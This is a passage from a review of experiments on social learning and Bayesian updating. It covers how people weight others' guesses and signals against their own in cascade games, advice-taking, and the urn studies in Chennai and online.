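| $50 | 81% | 98% | 34% | 39% |

Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong estimated a weight for each business in log odds. People gave accepted cards only 0.36 to 0.47 of the correct weight, but they gave refusals too much weight for five of the seven businesses, up to 1.67 times the correct amount for the cinema chain AMC. Amazon was an exception, with refusals given only 0.71 of the correct weight. An Amazon card is almost as good as cash, so a refusal is much stronger evidence about the signal than about taste.

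Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern without neighbours, with people overweighting weak signals and underweighting strong ones. Their formula doesn't seem to fully explain the answers here. With $30 in cash, it predicts average answers of about 82% after an accepted card and 33% after a refusal, but the actual averages were 77% and 29%. People inferred less from accepted cards and more from refusals than the formula predicts.

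Wrong expectations about others' tastes could explain both differences. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong calculated what people would have to believe about others for their answers to be Bayesian. People behaved as if 16% of others would take the card whatever the signal, when the true figure was 3%, which makes an accepted card seem less informative than it is. They also behaved as if only 22% to 31% would always take the cash, when half did, which makes a refusal seem stronger evidence against the card than it is. Nobody had told them the true figures, so the mistakes may reflect ignorance as well as bias.

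Participants' own tastes also affected how much they inferred from other people's decisions. They inferred about two percentage points more when they would have followed the signal in the same choice themselves than when they would have taken the cash regardless. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong think this is because people overestimate how many others share their tastes. That can't be the whole explanation, because even those who would always have taken the cash estimated that their group made up only 31% of the population.

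People still made errors when they were told about the neighbour's taste. In a second experiment, 226 participants also saw how the other person had rated the business. After a refusal, the average answer fell from 42% when the rating was negative to 28% when it was strongly positive, while the correct answer fell from 40% to 20%. After an accepted card, answers stayed around 76% whatever the rating, while the correct answers were between 94% and 100%.

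### Choosing between a ball and other people's guesses

People who distrust others' guesses should avoid them when another source of information is available. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, tested this with 144 students in groups of nine. Each student saw a ball that matched the state with probability 0.7 and then guessed the state, and 97.8% of these guesses followed the ball. The state could then change, with a known probability. Before guessing again, the students had to choose between seeing a new ball and seeing the group's earlier guesses.

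| Chance that the state stays the same | Chance of being right with a new ball | Chance of being right with the group's guesses | Students choosing the better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 82% | 79% |
| 60% | 70% | 58% | 79% |
| 10% | 70% | 82%, by going against the majority | 79% |

Every student played 48 rounds in which the new ball was better and 48 in which the group's guesses were better, so the experiment could detect a bias in either direction. Students showed no bias on average, but 19% chose the ball more than three quarters of the time (Duffy and colleagues call them lone wolves), and 17% chose the group's guesses that often (herd animals). Lone wolves lost 20% of the range between the worst and best possible expected earnings, herd animals lost 14%, and everyone else lost 6%.

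This is a useful corrective to the cascade experiments, where following others is usually the right choice after the first few guesses, so a person who always follows looks rational and one who never does looks biased. Duffy and colleagues also found both types when they reanalysed data from earlier cascade experiments.

The finding that people exaggerate others' mistakes is consistent with the lack of an average bias, because the choice of source is a coarse measure of trust. When the state has a 90% chance of staying the same, the group's guesses remain the better source unless its members go against their own ball more than 23% of the time. A student who expects an error rate of 10% instead of the true 2% will still choose correctly, but might give the guesses too little weight on a finer measure, such as a stated probability.

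Excessive trust in others' accuracy doesn't explain the herd animals either. When the state has a 60% chance of staying the same, the group's guesses are right only 58% of the time even if nobody makes a mistake. Students who still chose these guesses must have underestimated how quickly they went out of date, or just liked seeing what others had done. Lone wolves could in principle have expected error rates above 23%, but after every round they saw the true states and the others' guesses, including those they had chosen not to look at. After dozens of rounds, a fixed habit or a preference for working alone seems at least as likely an explanation.

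## Beliefs reported before and after a private signal

If subjects state a belief before and after drawing a ball, the first answer shows how much weight they gave the neighbour's guess, and the change in their answer shows how much they gave the ball. Choices alone show only the ratio of the two weights.

### Beliefs in a cascade game

Hung and Dominitz (2004), in *Homogeneous Actions and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, repeated the standard cascade experiment and also privately asked participants for their probabilities about the state and the signals. Cascades were as common as in experiments without these questions, so the questions probably didn't change how people played.

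In *Empirical models of discrete choice and belief updating in observational learning experiments*, Dominitz and Hung (2009) found that stated beliefs predicted choices and roughly matched how often each state occurred. Participants did not tend to overweight their own signals. Dominitz and Hung think earlier studies found overweighting because they used statistical models based on a wrong assumption about how people respond to previous guesses.

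Suppose, for example, that two neighbours guess X, the balls have a precision of 2/3, and a participant puts the probability of X at 62%, although two white balls would justify 80%. The participant then draws a black ball, gives it the correct weight, lowers the belief to 45%, and guesses Y. An analyst who sees only this guess and assumes that the participant started from 80% will conclude that the participant counted the black ball at least double. The two stated beliefs show that the participant gave the ball a weight of 1 and had already underweighted the neighbours' guesses before drawing it.

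Hung and Dominitz found no general tendency, but they did find systematic differences in how people updated, so not everyone was close to Bayesian. Beliefs also kept moving after a cascade had started, when further guesses should carry no information if everyone is rational. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues saw the same thing in another experiment with stated beliefs (*Fragility of information cascades*, 2010). They estimated that participants with balls of precision 2/3 expected their predecessors to make more errors than they made themselves. Better informed participants, who saw the same guesses but had balls of precision 4/5, expected fewer.

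### Two answers from the same subject

*Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment* (De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues, 2018) compares how people respond to a ball that agrees with their belief and to one that contradicts it. The participants were mainly undergraduates at University College London. The state was the value of a good, either 100 or 0, which we can treat as boxes X and Y. The neighbour saw a ball of precision 0.7 and stated the probability of X. The subject saw this number, but not the ball, and stated their own probability (the "first belief"). The subject then drew a separate ball of the same precision and stated a probability again. A quadratic scoring rule determined the payment for each answer.

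| Version | Participants | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 119 | 300 |
| Control, in which one person sees both balls | 36 | about 540 |
| Subjects judge which ball the neighbour saw | 56 | 420 |
| Precision varies from ball to ball | 44 | 660 |

The main experiment produced few pairs for its size because participants acted in sequences of up to ten, and only the second person in each sequence counts here. The experiment combines three variants, two of which used precisions between 0.70 and 0.71.

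The next table shows the updating weights. The calculation treats a neighbour's number above 50% as a white ball and one below 50% as a black ball. The last two rows leave out first beliefs of exactly 50%, because no ball can contradict them, and first beliefs of 0% or 100%, because the weight is then undefined.

| Evidence | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ball, with no neighbour | 0.73 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
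| The neighbour's number alone | 0.13 | 0.94 | 1.40 |
| Own ball, agreeing with the first belief | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| Own ball, contradicting the first belief | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.73 |

### How far subjects discounted the neighbour

De Filippis and colleagues conclude from the second row that subjects discount the neighbour's number, but the median subject discounted it by about the right amount. Neighbours put their number on the wrong side of 50% about 3.5% of the time, so the number carries about 0.92 times as much evidence as a ball, which is close to the median weight of 0.94. The neglect is in the lower part of the distribution. The lower quartile of first beliefs gave the neighbour's side a probability of 53%, compared with 65% after a ball.

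Subjects also responded to how confident the neighbour was. The median first belief was about 60% when the neighbour's number was between 50% and 67%, 68% when it was between 67% and 83%, and 75% when it was higher. A subject who knows that the ball has a precision of 0.7 should mostly ignore these differences, because the number matters only as evidence of the ball's colour. Numbers on the wrong side of 50% were typically about 27 points away from it, so mistakes were not concentrated near 50%, which would have been a reason to trust mild numbers less. Subjects may have distrusted hesitant neighbours or partly copied the number on the screen.

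### Balls that contradict the first belief

De Filippis and colleagues illustrate the main finding with an investor. An adviser says that a project has a 70% chance of success, and the investor, who doesn't fully trust the adviser, settles on 65%. The investor then receives separate information that would on its own imply a 30% chance. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

65/35 × 30/70 = 0.80,

or a probability of 44.3%.

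When the ball contradicted the advice, subjects behaved much as if it had also discredited the adviser and they had thrown out the advice, which would leave them at 30%. With the median weight of 1.70 on a contradicting ball, a belief of 65% falls to about 30%. A subject who starts at 70% falls to 36% instead of the correct 50%. An agreeing ball raises the same subject to 84%, almost exactly the correct figure. More than 70% of the answers after a contradicting ball were on the ball's side of 50%.

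The asymmetry appears only among subjects who had trusted the neighbour to begin with. When the first belief was between 50% and 67%, the median weights were 0.97 for agreeing balls and 0.96 for contradicting ones. When it was between 67% and 83%, they were 0.91 and 1.68. If we sort by the neighbour's number instead of the first belief, the weights differ clearly only for numbers above 83%, where they were 1.01 and 2.00.

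Earlier cascade experiments could not have detected this pattern, because choices reveal overweighting only when the ball contradicts the previous guesses. Pooling balls that contradict the previous guesses with balls that agree with them gives a median weight of 1.16, which may help explain why Dominitz and Hung found no general overweighting. *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2018) finds that stated beliefs in longer sequences fit a model in which people are overconfident in their own signals.

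### Why distrust alone cannot explain the asymmetry

A Bayesian who distrusts the neighbour will have a weaker first belief, but will still give the same weight to a ball that agrees with the neighbour's guess as to one that contradicts it. This is because, given the state, the subject's ball doesn't depend on the neighbour's ball or on whether the neighbour understood it. Distrust therefore changes the subject's starting odds, but not the likelihood ratio by which the ball multiplies them. Subjects could also be wrong about the precision of the balls, but that would change the weight of agreeing and contradicting balls equally.

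A Bayesian loses some trust in a neighbour when the ball contradicts the neighbour's guess. The investor's 65% implies an 87.5% chance that the adviser read the evidence correctly. Two independent signals of precision 0.7 disagree 42% of the time and agree 58% of the time, so the contrary information lowers the odds that the adviser read the evidence correctly from 7 to about 5.1 (7 × 42/58), a probability of 83.5%. The answer of 44.3% already includes this loss of trust.

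Suppose the investor mistakenly uses the lower figure to revise the 65% before applying the new information. The belief based on the advice falls to 63.4%, and the final answer is 42.6%, which corresponds to a weight of 1.08 on the contrary information. For this double counting to produce a median weight of 1.70, trust would have to fall much further than Bayes' rule allows.

### One person who sees both balls

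A habit of overweighting the latest or most surprising evidence can't explain the asymmetry in the main experiment, because the asymmetry reversed in a control without a neighbour. In the control, each participant saw a ball, stated a belief and then, in a random half of the rounds, saw a second ball and answered again. The median weight on the second ball was 1.30 when it agreed with the first belief and 1.00 when it contradicted that belief.

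The control is less conclusive about the neighbour's role, because a white ball and a black ball so obviously cancel out that a participant can answer 50% without calculating. Some participants in the control seem to have done this. Participants who had stayed at 50% after one ball nearly always stayed there after a ball of the other colour. In the main experiment, participants saw a number and a ball, which are harder to recognise as equal and opposite. A computer neighbour, as in Foroughifar's experiment, would be a better baseline.

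### Noise in the first answer

Noise in the first belief could also create an apparent asymmetry, because the weight on the ball is calculated from the difference between the two answers. Suppose a subject believes 70%, reports 80% by mistake, and then gives the correct second answer. The ball's weight appears to be 0.36 if the ball agrees with the first belief and 1.64 if it contradicts that belief. If the subject had reported 60% instead, the apparent weights would be 1.52 and 0.48, respectively.

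These errors roughly cancel out in the medians if subjects overstate and understate their first beliefs equally often, but not when the analyst sorts subjects by first belief, because the group with high first beliefs will include more people who overstated than understated. The contrast between strong and weak first beliefs is therefore less reliable than the overall asymmetry.

Noise could produce the overall medians of 0.96 and 1.70 only if it pushed first answers upwards on balance. For example, subjects could give every ball a weight of 1.33 and overstate their first belief by 0.37 of a ball, reporting 69% when they believe 62%. The control suggests that ordinary reporting errors don't work this way, because subjects there gave first answers on the same scale and under the same payment rule, yet did not give contradicting balls more weight. First answers were also no more scattered after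 a neighbour's number than after a ball. The middle half of the weights spanned 1.27 after a neighbour's number and 1.32 after a ball.

The control can't rule out errors that subjects make only when they have a neighbour's guess. A subject with no other information might copy the neighbour's number without really believing it, then drop it after seeing a ball. That would look like a sudden loss of trust, even though the subject never trusted the guess much.

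Reversed answers don't explain the result either. If a subject accidentally reported the reverse of their first belief, a white ball would seem to contradict that belief and to have an enormous effect. But defining agreement by the neighbour's number instead of the subject's first belief reclassifies only one observation. The result also remains when second answers of exactly 50% are left out. The median weight on contradicting balls then rises to 2.07, while the median weight on agreeing balls stays at 0.96.

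The asymmetry reappeared when the precision of each ball varied between 0.5 and 1 and only the person who drew the ball knew its precision. The median weights were 0.78 for agreeing balls and 2.47 for contradicting ones. The exact sizes of these weights are less informative, because a small change in belief after a nearly uninformative ball gives a huge weight. Subjects in this version did not discount the neighbour's number at the median, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on initial distrust.

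### Asking which ball the neighbour saw

To observe trust more directly, De Filippis and colleagues asked subjects for the probability that the neighbour's ball had been white. Subjects again answered before and after drawing their own ball. If the neighbour stated a number above 50%, an answer of 90% means the subject thinks there is a 10% chance that the neighbour put the number on the wrong side of 50%.

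The median first answer was 90%, so the typical subject expected about three times as many errors as neighbours made in the other versions. Under Bayes' rule, seeing their own ball should change this answer only slightly, raising it to 92.6% if the ball agrees with the neighbour's guess and lowering it to 86.7% if it contradicts the guess.

After agreeing balls, subjects changed their answers by about the right amount, with a median weight of 1.01. After contradicting balls, the median weight was 2.63, which would take a subject from 90% to 79%. The most common answer after a contradicting ball was 50%, as if the neighbour's number revealed nothing about what the neighbour had seen. Reactions varied widely, and in both cases at least a quarter of the weights were zero or lower.

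Some subjects may have confused the neighbour's ball with the state. When two balls conflict, the correct belief about the state goes from 70% to 50%, which in this version gives a weight of 2.63. But someone who made that mistake should also go from 70% to 84.5% after an agreeing ball, which gives the same weight, well above the observed median of 1.01. Confusion alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two cases.

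### Choosing a theory of the neighbour

De Filippis and colleagues propose that subjects have a range of possible probabilities that the neighbour is reliable, instead of a single one. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In their account, subjects consider several theories of how reliable the neighbour is, use the one that fits the evidence well enough, and choose again when new evidence arrives.

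In the model, a rational neighbour always puts the number on the correct side of 50%, while a random neighbour picks a number unrelated to the ball. The subject's theories differ in λ, the probability that the neighbour is random. When evidence arrives, the subject compares how likely it is with each type of neighbour:

probability of the evidence with a rational neighbour / probability of the evidence with a random neighbour.

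If this ratio is at least a threshold c, the subject adopts the most trusting theory, which has the lowest λ, and otherwise adopts the most distrustful one. The subject then applies Bayes' rule as if the chosen theory had been the only one all along. De Filippis and colleagues call this likelihood ratio test updating.

Suppose λ can be anything from 0 to 1 and the neighbour's number is 70%. If that number passes the test, the subject sets λ to 0, trusts the neighbour completely and reports 70%. An agreeing ball is further evidence that the neighbour is rational, so the subject keeps the same theory and reports 84.5%. A contradicting ball may push the ratio below the threshold. The subject then sets λ to 1, ignores the neighbour's number and updates from 50% to 30%. An observer who sees only the reports would conclude that the subject gave the contradicting ball a weight of 2, although the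 subject changed theories and gave it a weight of 1.

Weak evidence can cause a drastic change of theory. A contradicting ball multiplies the ratio by only 0.84, and an agreeing ball by 1.16, so a person loses most of their trust in the neighbour only if the neighbour's number had barely passed the test. Ortoleva's (2012) related model of belief revision focuses on people who abandon a theory after something they thought impossible or very unlikely, whereas a contradicting ball should occur here in about four rounds out of ten.

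De Filippis and colleagues fitted this rule and an ordinary Bayesian model to the data, allowing subjects to differ in how strongly they responded to balls. The Bayesian model gives λ = 0.30. Random neighbours are wrong half the time, so this implies an expected error rate of 15%, compared with the actual 3.5%. Under the rule, λ ranges from 0 to 0.30 and the threshold is about 1.7. Subjects initially trust only numbers above 83%, and when their own ball contradicts such a number, they stop trusting it in 69% of cases.

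The model with several theories fits better than the Bayesian model, but it has more parameters. To check whether the extra parameters explained the better fit, De Filippis and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from the Bayesian model and fitted both models to each. Only 0.8% of the simulated datasets showed an improvement as large as the one in the real data.

The fitted rule may not explain the whole asymmetry, even though it fits better. For a subject who treats every ball as having its true precision and sees a number above 83%, switching from λ = 0 to λ = 0.30 lowers the belief based on that number only from 70% to about 66%, and a contradicting ball then lowers it to about 45%. This corresponds to a weight of about 1.2, compared with an observed median of 2.00 after such numbers. The model can produce larger weights only for subjects who think the balls are more informative than they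 are. It also predicts that an agreeing ball will often make subjects start to trust numbers between 67% and 83%. De Filippis and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights don't show this.

### Updating every theory

People with several theories could instead keep them all and update each one by Bayes' rule, which is called full Bayesian updating. They then have a range of beliefs but must give one answer. A cautious person might choose the answer with the best worst-case payoff, which is 50% if the range includes 50% and otherwise the end of the range closest to 50%.

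| Evidence so far | Range of beliefs in X | Cautious answer | Answer after choosing one theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's number of 70% | 50% to 70% | 50% | 70% |
| The same number, then a white ball | 70% to 84.5% | 70% | 84.5% |
| The same number, then a black ball | 30% to 50% | 50% | 30% |

In this example, the cautious person ignores the contradicting ball entirely, while the subjects gave such balls too much weight. When De Filippis and colleagues fitted this model, they estimated both the lowest and highest λ at 0.30, which reduces the model to ordinary Bayesian updating. A version that allows for optimism did not fit significantly better. In later versions of the paper, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2020, 2022) also report that the results are inconsistent with full Bayesian updating.

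Sanchez (2017), in *Ambiguity in Social Learning*, looked for this kind of caution in a cascade experiment. People who assume the worst about others' rationality should be reluctant to follow previous guesses. Sanchez found no good evidence of this reluctance, even among participants who had avoided unknown probabilities in a separate task, and choices agreed with Bayes' rule in more than 80% of trials. This is evidence against the idea that people always use the most pessimistic theory, but not against the idea that they switch to it when their own signal contradicts a neighbour they had trusted.

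## Other people's signals shown directly

A subject who sees the neighbour's ball can ignore the guess. It no longer matters whether the neighbour is careless, bad at probability or guessing at random, because a white ball has the same likelihood ratio whoever drew it.

If people see a neighbour's ball directly and still give it less weight than their own, wrong expectations about the neighbour's guesses can't explain the difference. A general updating error can't explain it either, because it would affect their own balls just as much. *Why Are Rational Expectations Violated in Social Interactions?* (Foroughifar, 2021), another version of the paper on balls and guesses, uses the same three types of mistake, and a weight that depends on who drew the ball fits none of them. Conlon et al. looked for this difference in weight in three experiments and found it in each.

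### Strangers who share an urn

In the first experiment, 500 adults in Chennai, India, guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. Every number from 4 to 16 was equally likely, so the state had 13 possible values instead of two. Participants could base each guess on two sets of one, five or nine balls drawn from the urn. Each ball went back before the next was drawn. In a control round, the participant drew both sets. In the other rounds, the participant drew one set and the neighbour, a stranger using the same urn, drew the other.

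Both people earned the same amount, based on one randomly chosen guess by either of them, so neither could gain by hiding their own draws or ignoring their neighbour's. Each received 105 rupees for a perfect guess and 15 less for every ball of error. Average daily earnings in the sample were about 350 rupees.

Conlon et al. measure sensitivity by how much the guess rises for each net red ball (red minus white). A Bayesian who maximises expected earnings would have a sensitivity of about 0.72 to the second set. Participants who drew that set themselves had a sensitivity of 0.52.

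| How participants learned about the second set | Sensitivity | Shortfall from own draws |
|---|---|---|
| Drew it themselves | 0.52 | – |
| Discussion with the neighbour | 0.24 | 54% |
| Experimenter reported the neighbour's draws | 0.07 | 86% |
| The same report, then a discussion | 0.28 | 46% |
| Experimenter reported the neighbour's guess and number of draws | 0.08 | 85% |
| The same report, then a discussion | 0.16 | 69% |

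Part of the shortfall after a discussion arises because nobody passed the information on. Discussions lasted 48 seconds on average, and someone mentioned the colours drawn in only about half of those with a usable recording. The experimenter's report avoids this problem, yet participants reacted to it even less, with a sensitivity of 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some may have doubted the experimenter, since participants reacted more after they had a chance to check with the neighbour.

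Participants reacted no less to the neighbour's guess than to the neighbour's draws, at least before the discussion. This doesn't show that they trusted the neighbour's competence, because they ignored even the draws almost completely, and distrust could hardly have made them react less to the guess.

Neglecting the neighbour's draws reduced participants' earnings. Each extra ball in the second set raised expected earnings by 3.31 rupees when participants drew it themselves, but when the neighbour drew it, the gain was only 0.57 rupees after a discussion and 0.50 after the experimenter's report.

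The order of events could distort these comparisons. People may react most to the latest evidence, and the neighbour's draws always came second, so Conlon et al. compare them with the second set that participants drew in the control round. Tiredness is harder to rule out because the control round was always one of the first two, while the experimenter reported draws only in the last three. A general loss of interest would therefore look like neglect of the neighbour's draws. Conlon et al. correct for changes over the session, but the correction relies on the discussion rounds, which took place both early and late. *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the treatments in the same data without this correction and finds a shortfall of about 50%, which is a safer summary of this experiment than 86%.

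### Watching the neighbour draw

Conlon et al. then recruited 292 more people in Chennai and varied how they learned about the neighbour's draws. The pandemic ended the experiment well short of the planned 800 participants. This experiment had no control round, so the table compares reactions to the two sets of draws within the same guess.

| How participants learned the neighbour's draws | Sensitivity to own draws | Sensitivity to neighbour's draws | Shortfall | p-value |
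|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 87% | <0.01 |
| Experimenter's summary | 0.59 | 0.25 | 58% | 0.02 |
| Experimenter's report, one ball at a time | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.18 |
| Summary, with no earlier guess | 0.58 | 0.34 | 43% | 0.12 |
| Summary before their own draws | 0.74 | 0.34 | 53% | 0.04 |
| Watched the neighbour draw | 0.63 | 0.37 | 41% | 0.04 |

The versions in the middle rows test simple explanations for the shortfall. People might react less to a summary than to balls they see one by one, or they might cling to a guess they have already made. The shortfall remained in every version, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

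The last row is the most informative. The two participants sat in the same booth and watched each other draw from the urn, in random order, so neither had to rely on a report of what the other drew. They still reacted 41% less to the neighbour's balls than to their own. This estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is consistent with a shortfall anywhere from almost zero to about 80%.

### Clicking to draw a ball

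The third experiment was much larger, with 4,489 online participants from the UK and the US. The three versions in the table cover 3,992 of them, and each person played five rounds of one version. A random half saw their own balls first and the others saw the neighbour's first, so a tendency to favour early or late evidence would affect both sets of balls equally.

| Version | Sensitivity to own draws | Sensitivity to neighbour's draws | Shortfall |
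|---|---|---|---|
| Click to draw own balls, read a summary of the neighbour's | 0.52 | 0.43 | 17% |
| Click to draw own balls, watch the neighbour's appear | 0.53 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Watch both sets appear | 0.48 | 0.46 | 4% |

In the last version, only a label showed whose ball participants were looking at, and the 4% shortfall was not statistically significant. Having to click for their own balls seems to explain most of the gap in the other two versions.

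Conlon et al. think people pay more attention to information they have acted to obtain. Clicking may make participants feel that the balls are their own, but it also forces them to look at the screen, because no ball appears until they click. They can look away while the neighbour's balls appear. An experimenter could separate the effect of ownership from that of attention by making participants click for the neighbour's balls too.

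Participants don't seem to discount the neighbour's draws on purpose. Afterwards, 77% said they had treated their own draws and the neighbour's the same, but they were still 15% less sensitive to the neighbour's. Doubling the stakes made no significant difference. Neither did telling participants that the neighbour would not be guessing, which should have removed any wish to beat the neighbour.

Memory may explain part of the gap. After the last round, 60% of participants correctly recalled their own draws and 55% recalled the neighbour's. Those who recalled both sets were 9% less sensitive to the neighbour's draws than to their own (p = 0.06). We can't infer from this how much memory matters, because people who recall both sets are probably more careful in general. People may also forget the neighbour's draws because they never meant to use them.

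### Estimating weights and noisy choices together

Sensitivity is a crude measure because it ignores the total number of balls a participant saw. It treats one red ball the same as five red and four white, since both amount to one net red ball, but the guess with the highest expected earnings is 12 in the first case and 11 in the second. Guesses also had to lie between 4 and 16, so random errors near either limit pull the average guess towards the middle.

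Conlon et al. therefore also estimate a model in which each set of draws has its own updating weight. The participant's belief that the urn contains s red balls is proportional to

P(own draws | s)^w₁ × P(neighbour's draws | s)^w₂.

The participant then estimates the expected earnings from each possible guess, with some random error, and picks the guess with the highest estimate. This is the logit formula that Goeree and colleagues used for cascades, extended from two options to 13.

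| Experiment and version | Weight on own draws | Weight on neighbour's draws |
|---|---|---|
| Chennai, watched the neighbour draw | 1.51 | 0.60 |
| Online, click and summary | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Online, click and watch | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Online, watch both | 0.46 | 0.36 |

In the model's estimates, participants put 0.10 less weight on the neighbour's draws than on their own even without clicking, a statistically significant shortfall of 22%. Clicking increased the difference to 0.15 or 0.17. The label alone therefore produces most of the online gap in this analysis, but almost none of it in the simpler one. The model has the advantage of handling the number of draws, but it requires assuming that participants are indifferent to risk.

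Online participants who clicked gave the neighbour's draws a weight of 0.34, when the correct weight is 1. They also gave their own draws only about half the correct weight, so roughly three quarters of the 0.66 shortfall comes from a general tendency to underweight draws. In Chennai, by contrast, participants seem to have given their own draws at least the correct weight, but those estimates are much less precise.

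### Husbands and wives

Conlon and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 400 married couples in Chennai and found that husbands were 46% less sensitive to their wives' draws than to their own. Wives were only 10% less sensitive to their husbands' draws, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Since wives also drew balls by hand, this suggests that drawing a ball by hand isn't enough to make people favour it. When the experimenter reported the draws, husbands were 83% less sensitive to their wives' draws than to their own, although that figure depends on the same kind of correction for round order as in the experiment with strangers.

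Men and women who worked with strangers both discounted the other person's draws by about half. Husbands therefore treated their wives' draws much like a stranger's, while wives discounted their husbands' draws less than a stranger's. The couples and the strangers were recruited separately, so they may differ in other ways, but adjusting for characteristics such as age, earnings and confidence didn't remove the difference.

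Wives tended to think that their husbands were better at the task, although the two did equally well. That belief might justify giving more weight to a husband's guess, but not to his draws. Conlon and colleagues suggest that wives may follow a norm of deferring to their husbands. In discussion rounds, participants gave relatively more weight to the draws of the spouse who had more say at home. This is only a correlation, and it didn't appear when the experimenter reported the draws or the guess.

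Couples also made a joint guess, in which they gave both spouses' draws about equal weight. Only half the participants repeated that guess when they answered privately afterwards. Some husbands may have agreed to a compromise without changing their minds.

### Research on taking advice

Psychologists call the tendency to favour one's own opinion egocentric discounting. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* cites a comprehensive review of it and reports that people in social psychology, cultural evolution and economics experiments consistently underuse information from others.

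In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and revises their own. The weight on the other person's estimate is the share of the gap between the two estimates that the participant closes. Someone who says 40, sees 60 and changes to 48 has given the other person's estimate a weight of 0.4.

The average weight people give another person's estimate is usually below 0.5. It was 0.37 in *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* and 0.39 in an experiment in *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex*. In *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, ten-year-olds gave both estimates about equal weight, while twenty-year-olds gave the other person's a weight of about 0.2. Participants in *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* saw three other people's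 estimates and moved between 28% and 42% of the way towards the average of the three, whereas equal weight on all four estimates would have moved them 75% of the way.

These results fit the Chennai experiments, but a weight below 0.5 is not necessarily a mistake. Equal weights are best only if both estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent. With independent errors, the correct weight on the other person's estimate is

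own error variance / (own error variance + other person's error variance).

A weight of 0.37 on the other person's estimate is correct if that person's error variance is 1.7 times one's own. Participants could reasonably believe the other person's estimate is that much noisier, because they know how they arrived at their own and may have little idea how the other person arrived at theirs. In the two experiments with average weights of 0.37 and 0.39, participants moved further toward the other person's estimate when they were less certain themselves and when the other person was more confident, which is consistent with Bayes' rule if confidence reflects accuracy.

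In the experiment with adolescents, the other person's estimate always pointed towards the truth, so participants would have done better to give it more weight. Not doing so was an error only if they had reason to expect the estimate to point that way. When the signals are balls drawn from a shared urn, participants know exactly how informative each set is, so a Bayesian has no reason to treat their own set differently from the other person's.

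### Why Foroughifar found no gap

Foroughifar found no significant difference between error rates for a ball and for a neighbour's guess shown together with the neighbour's ball. This seems to contradict Conlon et al., but differences between the two tasks could explain most of the disagreement.

In both of Foroughifar's tasks, a ball appeared on the screen without the subject drawing it, much as in the online version without clicking, where the gap was small. If people favour evidence because they produced it, these subjects had no reason to favour either ball.

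A choice between two boxes also measures weight only roughly. Suppose the ball has a precision of 0.7 and stated beliefs vary around 70% enough to put 3.1% of them on the wrong side of 50%. With the same variation, a weight 22% lower would raise this share to about 7%. Only 39 subjects saw the neighbour's ball, and if they varied as much as Foroughifar's other subjects, the standard error would be about three points, so the experiment could easily have missed this increase. A weight 60% lower, as the model implies for people who watched their neighbour draw in Chennai, would put about 22% of beliefs on the wrong side, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected that.

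Foroughifar's subjects had only one ball to interpret, while participants in the other experiments usually had two sets to combine, but this difference seems less important. Half of the online participants made their first guess after seeing only the neighbour's draws, and the rest after seeing only their own. When people had to click for their own balls, first guesses were 17% less sensitive to a summary of the neighbour's draws than to their own, and 10% less sensitive to balls they watched appear. When nobody had to click, there was no shortfall.

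Foroughifar's subjects were also more educated, with about 15 years of education on average, compared with eight or nine in Chennai. But the online participants also had about 15 years and still showed a gap when they clicked. Within the three experiments, Conlon et al. did not find that less educated people discounted the neighbour more. In the first, the more educated half had the larger gap, though the difference could be due to chance.

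A choice between two options can reveal the discount when the evidence is finely balanced. Conlon et al. reanalysed a cascade experiment by Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005), in which some participants could see their predecessors' signals as well as their choices. When participants had seen equally many signals in total for each option, they were much more likely to choose an option if their own signal favoured it. But their own signal always came last, so they may only have been overreacting to the latest evidence.

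Foroughifar concludes that people neglect neighbours because they are unsure how neighbours behave. This explanation may therefore be right for that task but incomplete for others. Some of the extra weight that participants in cascade experiments give their own signal may be unrelated to their neighbours' mistakes. The same could be true of the lower prices that Çelen and colleagues' students offered for guesses.

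### An experiment to separate the explanations

Liang (2026), in *Decomposing Differences in Learning from Private and Social Information*, registered an experiment that should help measure each of these influences. Liang plans to recruit 350 people online and show each one four kinds of information in random order.

| What the participant sees | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| A ball the participant draws by clicking | – |
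| A ball drawn for another participant | The ball belongs to someone else |
| The guess of a robot that always follows its ball | The participant has to infer the ball from the guess |
| The guess of another participant | The guesser may make mistakes |

For each kind, participants complete five rounds with precisions between 0.71 and 0.88. They see one piece of evidence at a time and state a probability, so Liang can estimate a separate updating weight for each row. If Conlon et al. are right about evidence that people produce themselves, the weight should be lower in the second row than in the first. If people mainly distrust their neighbours, it should be lower in the last row than in the one before it. The registration gives 31 October 2026 as the end of data collection, and Liang doesn't seem to have published results yet.

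The design improves on Foroughifar's because everyone sees the robot's guess, so each person's reaction to it is a baseline for their reaction to a human guess. Liang will show real guesses from the rounds in which other participants drew a ball, and can use the error rate of those guesses to work out how much of the difference between the two reactions is justified. Participants will also say how likely they think it is that the other person saw each colour of ball.

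Participants will then choose between small sums of money and one more piece of information to use in a final guess with a fixed bonus. They will have no other evidence in that round, so even a single ball will be valuable, unlike in Çelen and colleagues' experiment.

The comparisons can't separate some explanations. The first two rows differ both in whose ball it is and in whether the participant clicks for it, so Liang can't tell which difference matters. People who distrust robots as much as they distrust people will show no drop between the last two rows, so their distrust will look like difficulty in working out what the robot saw.

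Noise could also affect the estimates. Liang plans to replace the lowest and highest 5% of reports at each precision with less extreme values. This won't remove reversed answers if more than 5% of reports are on the wrong side of 50%, as they were after a neighbour's guess in Foroughifar's experiment. If Liang's participants make similar mistakes, some of the apparent lower weight on guesses will come from people who mixed up the boxes.

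## Double counting in sequences of guesses

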